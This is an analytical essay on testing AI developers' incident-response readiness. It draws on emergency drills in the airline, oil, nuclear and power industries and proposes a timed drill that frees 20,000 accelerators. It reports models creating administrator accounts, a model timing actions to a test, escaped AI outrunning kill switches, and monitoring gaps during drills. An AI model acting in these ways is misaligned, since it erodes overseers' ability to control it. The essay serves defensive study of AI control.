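In return, the airlines can compete every year for the military's peacetime charter flights and for government employee travel contracts, even if they are never called on in an emergency. The military also pays for the flights it orders in an emergency. An airline that refused to provide those flights could lose years of government business, which is probably a stronger threat than a single fine.

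The military has activated the fleet for three operations. It called up the first stage in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the second in January 1991. Civilian aircraft carried roughly 60% of the troops who flew to the Gulf and about a quarter of the air cargo. The military used the first stage again in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. It has never used the third stage.

The latest activation was on 22 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The Defense Department called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, about 4% of the roughly 450 then in the fleet. The aircraft carried evacuees onward from bases outside the country and did not fly into Kabul. The department expected no major effect on commercial flights. The activation was closer to a developer lending 8,000 of its 200,000 accelerators than to one stopping its largest training run.

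The airlines also had some warning each time. The 1990 activation came 15 days after the invasion of Kuwait, the 2003 one almost six weeks before the war began, and the 2021 one a week after Kabul fell. The record is good evidence that companies will give up productive equipment under a standing agreement, but weaker evidence of what they can do overnight. The 2021 announcement also didn't include when each aircraft was ready.

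| Industry | Deadline | Who chooses the test date | What must move in a test | Cost of failing | Real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Often 60 and 90 minutes after declaration | Usually the operator | Staff, in some call-out drills | Extra inspection; possible shutdown | None as severe as 1979 since the rules began |
| Oil terminals and vessels | 1 hour for boom and 2 for skimmers at terminals; longer for other equipment | The government, in unannounced exercises | Boom and skimmers | Repeat exercise, enforcement or loss of the plan | Firefighting vessel took 31 hours to reach the Golden Ray |
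| Power stations in PJM | When PJM calls | Largely the owner | Electricity, in a seasonal test | About $1.8 billion charged after Elliott, then reduced | 24% of capacity failed |
| Airlines | 24 or 48 hours after a mission is assigned | No regular surprise call-up | Aircraft and crews, in an activation | Possible loss of government business | Aircraft served in all three operations |

### Announced and unannounced tests

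An unannounced test finds faults that people would correct, perhaps without noticing, if they knew the date. The clearest examples come from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore oil platforms and ran 14 surprise exercises in each of 2018 and 2019. BSEE's summary, *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020), describes emergency staff who let the first call go to voicemail because they didn't recognise the number and assumed it was spam. They would have been waiting for the call in an announced exercise. BSEE also told companies to keep an up-to-date list of the people with authority to start a response, which someone preparing for a known date would probably check the week before.

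Surprise matters less for finding equipment faults. In one BSEE exercise, crews took their equipment to the place named in the plan and found the water unexpectedly shallow. In another, a simulated power cut left the operator unable to use an underwater robot to work the valves that seal a well. An announced test could have found either problem, provided that people had to use the equipment. A tabletop discussion would probably have missed both, because everyone would have assumed that the water was deep enough and the robot had power.

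Deployment is expensive, though, and regulators tend to do less of it. Of BSEE's 28 exercises, 17 tested only how people organised the response, and 11 were full-scale exercises with equipment. Full-scale exercises fell from eight in the first year to three in the second, and bad weather forced BSEE to postpone the deployment part of one of those. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the cheaper exercise would be to ask an engineer which training jobs could stop. The equivalent of a full-scale exercise would be to stop those jobs, which would show whether the engineer was right.

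Surprise makes a test more realistic but harder to run well. In several large BSEE exercises, companies mistook the government's evaluators for participants and lost time dealing with them. Participants sometimes didn't know who had authority to give instructions. BSEE planned to separate its staff's roles more clearly in response. A company might fail such a test partly because of the tester's mistakes.

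An outside timekeeper matters most when the result is close to the deadline. A nuclear operator that scores its own drills may honestly judge a slightly late decision to be on time. A Coast Guard officer who allows a delay also uses judgement, but doesn't work for the company being tested. Publishing the actual time, as well as whether the company passed, would let others see how much judgement was involved.

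The evidence about consequences for failing a test is mixed. Companies have little reason to prepare if failing has no consequences, but a severe penalty gives them more reason to dispute the result, as the power station owners did. Requiring another exercise soon afterwards gives them less reason to dispute the result than a severe penalty does, and it shows whether they have fixed the fault.

None of these regimes provides a clean comparison of the same companies' times with and without warning. The case for surprise tests rests on the kinds of fault BSEE found and on the gap in the electricity industry between test results on convenient days and performance in a storm. This evidence is fairly persuasive about whether people answer the phone, but less so about how much a surprise test would lower a typical AI developer's score.

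### Where the comparison with AI fails

An oil company knows that a spill will need boom and skimmers, even if it doesn't know where the oil will go. A nuclear plant has a list of readings at which it must declare an emergency. AI developers have much less idea of what an incident will involve. Anyone who had based a test on Anthropic's first transcript search, for example, would have seriously misjudged the resources that the full investigation needed.

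The older tests are easier to interpret because they involve standard equipment. A megawatt from one power station can replace a megawatt from another, and an airliner that flew to London yesterday can probably fly to a military base tomorrow. Accelerators are less interchangeable, and their work is harder to observe. An observer can see from the shore whether boom is in the water, but can't see whether a busy cluster is being used to investigate an incident.

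An AI model might also interfere deliberately with the response, unlike oil or cold weather. OpenAI's responders found administrator accounts that models had created, so they could not assume that the cluster's controls were trustworthy. Nuclear plants are a better comparison than oil terminals because they prepare for human attackers, but an AI model, unlike those attackers, can be running on the equipment that the responders need.

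The older industries have had decades to learn from failures, and their equipment changes slowly. The NRC could draw on some 40 years of experience when it reconsidered how quickly staff should arrive, but AI developers' published incident records are mostly from 2026. A developer may also replace much of its fleet and reorganise its teams within two years, so under a test schedule copied from nuclear plants, its latest results would often predate those changes.

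## How an AI developer could be tested against a deadline

No AI developer or government appears to have published results from a timed test of a developer moving accelerators and staff to an incident. Governments and companies have talked through imagined incidents, and several researchers have proposed timing how fast someone can stop a model. A test of the invented promise would therefore be new. That promise is to provide 20,000 of 200,000 accelerators and 60 qualified staff within 24 hours of a declared incident, for 14 days. But engineers already carry out most of the steps separately, because large training jobs often stop and restart.

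### What people have proposed or tried

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes an international body that could order an emergency halt to AI development. Regulators would hold regular drills to find out how long they need to halt a training run or withdraw a released model. The drills wouldn't show whether the developer could then use the freed accelerators. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that they can respond to emergencies, but don't specify a drill or a time limit.

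In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that it says can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, it gets no more output from the model, but its own code keeps running. The 35 seconds therefore measures how soon the output stops, and freeing all the job's accelerators for other work may take longer.

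Others want proof that such controls work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach any system. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work.

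An order to stop an AI system can be harder to carry out than to give. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough to matter. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection also kept running on backup generators. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who may order a stop and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) adds that officials would need to know which mechanism suits the incident and how to contact whoever controls it.

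Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of whether governments could respond to an AI crisis in time. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a released model, and rated 13 of them against imagined scenarios. A capability counted as deployable if a competent government could use it within the scenario's timescale without having prepared for it. They judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need preparation. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement rather than timed trials, gave each capability at most two ratings, and describe the results as illustrative.

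The exercises so far have mostly been discussions. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information about a simulated incident. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* calls it the federal government's first such exercise on AI security with private companies. In October 2026 OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Fakti.bg's *AI companies are preparing for a possible catastrophic crisis*. None of these accounts mentions anyone moving accelerators or timing a response. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that reported a live emergency drill, gave a time only for replacing a released model.

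### The test, step by step

The tester and the developer first agree on a range of scenarios and a short list of jobs that nobody may interrupt. The tester then chooses a scenario, a start time and a sample task, and leaves a sealed copy of these choices with a third party so that neither side can change them. Only one person at the developer knows the date, a safety officer who can cancel the test. The table shows how a successful test might go, with invented times.

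| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The tester sends a simulated alert through the developer's usual monitoring system |
| 02:55 | The officer on call declares an incident, which starts the 24-hour clock |
| 03:00 | The developer calls its 60 staff, and the scheduler warns the selected jobs |
| 03:10 | The jobs have saved their state and stopped, freeing 20,000 accelerators |
| 04:50 | The response model is running in a secure environment, and 20 staff have logged in |
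| 05:00 | The timed sample task begins |
| 07:00 | The sample task ends |
| 07:10 | The developer returns the accelerators to their old jobs |
| 07:45 | The last of the old jobs is running normally again |

Mobilisation takes two hours and five minutes from declaration, or two hours and 50 minutes from the alert. The tester should publish both.

**Declaration.** The alert shouldn't be labeled as an exercise, because the tester wants to know whether the officer would declare an incident at two in the morning. Once the officer has decided, the tester reveals the exercise before anyone warns customers or files a legal report. If the officer dismisses the alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with a real one in June 2026, the test ends and outsiders learn that the promise might never take effect.

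**Preemption.** The tester picks the jobs to interrupt at random from those running at that moment. Some training systems already handle such interruptions. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes a system that Google uses for advertising models, in which a job that receives a preemption notice finishes its outstanding work, saves its progress and exits. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for WeChat that tries to save an extra copy of a job's progress when live services need the accelerators back, and can later resume the job on a different number of accelerators.

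Models that serve customers are harder to interrupt than training jobs. *ModelLess* (2026) explains that a training job can tolerate minutes of interruption, but a live model has to be back within seconds and may be holding requests that cannot be rerun. An early test should probably use only training jobs, although it would not show whether the developer would take accelerators from paying customers.

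The tester also has to see where the freed accelerators go. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that after OpenAI restricted its Astra model on 7 August 2026, its GPU allocation to models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall. A tester who counted only the GPUs taken from models of that class would have greatly overestimated how many were free for an incident. The tester should therefore count the accelerators running the response job.

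The staff call-out goes to all 60 people. The 20 on the first shift have to log in and open the systems they would need, and the other 40 confirm when they could start. A one-night test can't show whether the developer could keep the roster filled for 14 days, so the tester would have to check the later shifts on paper.

The sample task has to be large enough to require every promised accelerator. Suppose that in earlier trials one accelerator running a named model reviewed 50 transcripts an hour. In two hours, 20,000 accelerators could review 2 million, so the tester might ask for 1.8 million. A developer that had secretly delivered only half the accelerators would finish about 1 million. The tester also hides 200 transcripts of serious misbehaviour among them, and staff have to confirm those the model flags. If each takes ten minutes, 20 people can check 240 in two hours.

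Transcript review wouldn't show whether the links between chips are fast enough for training, so some tests should use a different task, such as loading an earlier saved version of a large model and training it for two hours.

**Release.** The tester confirms that each interrupted job resumes from its saved state, and records how long that takes. This step protects the developer's work and measures how much the test disrupted it.

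### How long large jobs take to save and restart

Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of their state that they can resume from. Engineers have published restart times mainly because chips fail so often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster that several companies used to train a language model. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) breaks down the start-up time of a smaller job. *PHOENIX* (2026) and *Leto* (2026) introduce faster recovery methods, but the table uses their measurements of existing methods, which a developer is more likely to have.

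| Source | Size of job | Time to save | Time to restart | Lost work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PHOENIX* | 64 machines | 9 seconds | 150 seconds | Everything since the last checkpoint |
| *Leto* | 64 GPUs | – | 35 seconds | 53 seconds to repeat it |
| *Optimizing Effective Training Time* | 128 GPUs | – | Up to 51 minutes | – |
| Lablup | 480 GPUs | 18–32 seconds | 33 minutes on average to load | 59 minutes on average |
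| Salpekar and colleagues | About 98,000 GPUs | – | Up to 10 minutes | – |

Restart time depends heavily on software and storage, not just on the job's size. Lablup's job took over three times as long to load as Meta's far larger one took to restart. When Lablup's machines reloaded a model, they read data at about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which 2,048 GPUs needed 1,000 seconds just to set up communication with each other. Meta's engineers, using customised software, did this for 98,000 GPUs in about 200 seconds. A tester therefore can't estimate one developer's restart time from another's.

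Unlike a job that fails, a job interrupted on purpose has time to save first, so it should lose very little work. But the developer can't rely on spare machines to restart it quickly. ByteDance keeps a few machines on standby to replace any that fail, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), and those few couldn't replace 20,000 accelerators that had moved to an incident. The interrupted job has to get its accelerators back. When Meta's engineers returned every GPU to the company's private cloud and requested them again, this step alone took up to five minutes.

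Even the longest time in the table is a small part of a 24-hour deadline, so the published evidence suggests that stopping and restarting jobs isn't the main obstacle. Setting up a secure environment and finding the right people would probably take longer.

### What a test would cost

Holding 20,000 accelerators for four hours uses 80,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost $240,000 at an assumed $3 each. That price is higher than the $2 in earlier examples, to avoid understating the cost, but it may still be too low. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that repeated work after 419 failures in one of Meta's training runs would cost up to $15 million at Google's cloud prices. With 4,096 GPU-hours lost per failure, this implies a price of about $8.70 per GPU-hour in mid-2025, which would raise the cost of the test to roughly $700,000. A developer that owns its chips or rents them in bulk probably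 pays less, and prices may have changed since.

The cost depends more on which jobs lose accelerators than on the hourly price. If the 20,000 accelerators belong to a run that uses 100,000, the whole run may have to stop, and the other 80,000 may be idle for four hours. The table is based on an assumed restart time of ten minutes.

| Source of the 20,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours, including the restart | Cost at $3 |
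|---|---|---|
| Smaller jobs that use exactly 20,000 | 83,000 | $250,000 |
| One run of 100,000 that stops completely | 417,000 | $1.25 million |

If the large run saves a checkpoint every half-hour and has no time to save another before it stops, it also loses 15 minutes of work on average, which costs another $75,000. The new model would be ready about four hours later. Twenty staff working for four hours would add $16,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier.

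A developer could reduce these costs. In the invented timeline, the accelerators sit idle for 100 minutes until the response model and staff are ready, which accounts for $100,000 of the $240,000. The developer could instead prepare the response first and interrupt the old jobs only when it was ready. It might also be able to avoid stopping the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues designed a method that divides a run into copies of the model, each using thousands of GPUs, so that if one copy fails, the others continue. A developer might be able to use the GPUs from some of these copies for an incident, although Meta built the method for brief failures.

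If the sample task searched real transcripts that nobody had yet reviewed, part of the test's cost would also pay for a useful safety check. Two tests a year would cost $0.5 million to $2.5 million, while an idle reserve of the same size would cost hundreds of millions.

### How many passes are enough?

A developer that meets the deadline with probability r passes n independent tests in a row with probability rⁿ. If r is 90%, it has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 in a row. So after 29 passes and no failures, an outsider can be 95% confident that the developer meets the deadline at least 90% of the time. Showing 95% reliability with the same confidence takes 59 passes and no failures.

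| Passes in a row | Time needed at two tests a year | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | At least 22% |
| 4 | 2 years | At least 47% |
| 10 | 5 years | At least 74% |
| 29 | 14.5 years | At least 90% |
| 59 | 29.5 years | At least 95% |

If the developer fails one test, an outsider would need 46 tests in total to show 90% reliability, which would take much longer. If the developer then repairs the fault, the earlier results no longer apply to its current system. Two full tests a year therefore can't establish high reliability before the developer has replaced much of its fleet. They are still worth running, because a single failure can reveal a serious problem.

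Small tests can measure how reliably a developer responds on time. A tester could interrupt jobs on 200 random accelerators for half an hour each week, and call five random people from the roster at a random hour each month. Each interruption would cost about $300, excluding the cost of restarting the jobs. After 59 weeks without a failure, an outsider would have good evidence about how reliably the developer can carry out small preemptions. Meta's engineers did something similar to check a tool that finds faulty machines. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs, each using hundreds of GPUs, and the tool found the right machine 97.8% of the time.

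Small tests can miss faults that appear only at scale. The cluster that Lablup studied had a storage bottleneck when 60 machines worked together, but not in tests with two to four. At Meta, setting up communication took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A tester could add occasional tests with 2,000 and 5,000 accelerators to see whether the times grow, and use the two full tests to look for bottlenecks.

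Results for separate parts also don't carry over directly to the whole response. Suppose preemption, loading, staff call-out and the sample task each work 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four work in the same response only about 81% of the time.

Repeated passes under unchanged conditions are not independent either. Lablup recorded 12 series in which software automatically restarted a failed training job, usually after about 11 minutes. In eight of the series, every retry failed, presumably because the same fault was still there, so each new attempt added little information. Similarly, if a developer always has spare accelerators on Tuesday mornings, passing 52 Tuesday tests is almost no evidence that it would pass on a Saturday night when its largest run is active.

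A standard rough correction for correlated tests divides the number of tests, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two results. With a correlation of 0.2, 52 weekly tests count as about five independent ones. The tester can lower the correlation by varying the hour, the data centre, the type of job and the people on call, and by testing again after major software changes.

### How a test could mislead

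A developer could pass every test and still fail in an incident, sometimes without trying to deceive anyone. Each countermeasure in the table has a drawback.

| Problem | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The date leaks | Choose the date at random and tell one person | Fewer people can prevent an accident |
| The developer keeps a reserve only for show | Compare job records from the weeks before and after the test | The tester sees confidential plans |
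| The developer interrupts only low-value jobs | Draw jobs at random, weighted by their number of accelerators | A test may stop the most important training run |
| Responders come from other safety work | Require a minimum number from product teams | Customers' projects lose staff at short notice |
| The drill is easier than an incident | Take away tools that an incident might disable | More disruption and a greater risk of mistakes |

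The tester could pick dates at random, with a 1 in 180 chance of a test each day. This gives about two tests a year on average, and a developer that has just passed one can't assume the next is far off. But about 13% of years would have no test. Setting a maximum gap between tests would prevent this, though the developer could then guess the date more easily as the maximum approached.

A developer that suspects a test could cheat by moving, for example, 20,000 accelerators from its main training run to unimportant, easily interrupted work, then moving them back afterwards. Keeping such a reserve at all times would not be deceptive. The job records would show a sudden rise in interruptible work before the test and a fall after it. Because these records could also reveal when the next model will be ready, the developer may insist that the tester read them on its premises and publish only the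 totals.

In the weighted draw, a run that occupies half the fleet has a 50% chance of being selected first, so the developer might face the $1.25 million version of the test quite often. A cheaper compromise would be to include the largest run in only one full test a year, without revealing which test.

The effect of borrowing staff from other work is hard to notice in a short drill. A safety researcher can leave their work for one night without much harm, but a 14-day absence could stop an important project. The tester should ask each responder what work they would put aside for two weeks, and ask the responder's manager whether the manager would agree to the delay.

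It may be impossible to make a drill as hard as a real incident. A tester could imitate part of what OpenAI's responders faced after the Hugging Face attack by declaring the main scheduler untrustworthy, which would force engineers to use backup controls, or by forbidding use of the developer's most advanced model. Trying this first on an isolated group of 2,000 accelerators would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would give weaker evidence about whether the developer could keep its full promise.

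### Could a live test make AI less safe?

A live test could interrupt monitoring. If monitoring adds 20% overhead, as OpenAI estimates, a test that took 20,000 accelerators from monitors alone could leave models running unsupervised on as many as 100,000 others, which is too great a risk for a rehearsal.

The tester can avoid gaps in monitoring by requiring each monitor to run until the activity it covers stops, and to be working again before that activity resumes. If a test stops models and their monitors together, 20,000 freed accelerators would include about 16,700 that ran models and 3,300 that monitored them. The remaining models would keep all of their monitors. Restarting jobs is riskier than stopping them, because a job might return with the wrong permissions or in a less secure environment. Checking each job before it restarts would make the test longer and more expensive, but it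 seems necessary for jobs that run capable agents.

A test also occupies the people who would respond to a real incident. If the chance of an incident is 5% a year and the developer runs two four-hour tests a year, the chance that an incident begins during a test by coincidence is about 1 in 22,000 a year. The risk would be higher if an attacker learned the date and waited for it, or if a model with access to internal messages timed its actions to the test. The safety officer should cancel the test as soon as a credible real alert arrives. The developer might then be better prepared than usual, because its responders would be awake and 20,000 accelerators would already be free.

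These dangers justify strict limits on live tests, but they are a weak reason never to hold one. Without tests, the developer would stop jobs on 20,000 accelerators for the first time during a real incident, with the same risk to its monitors and less time to protect them. The developer could start testing with 200 accelerators and increase the number only while every running model stays under supervision.
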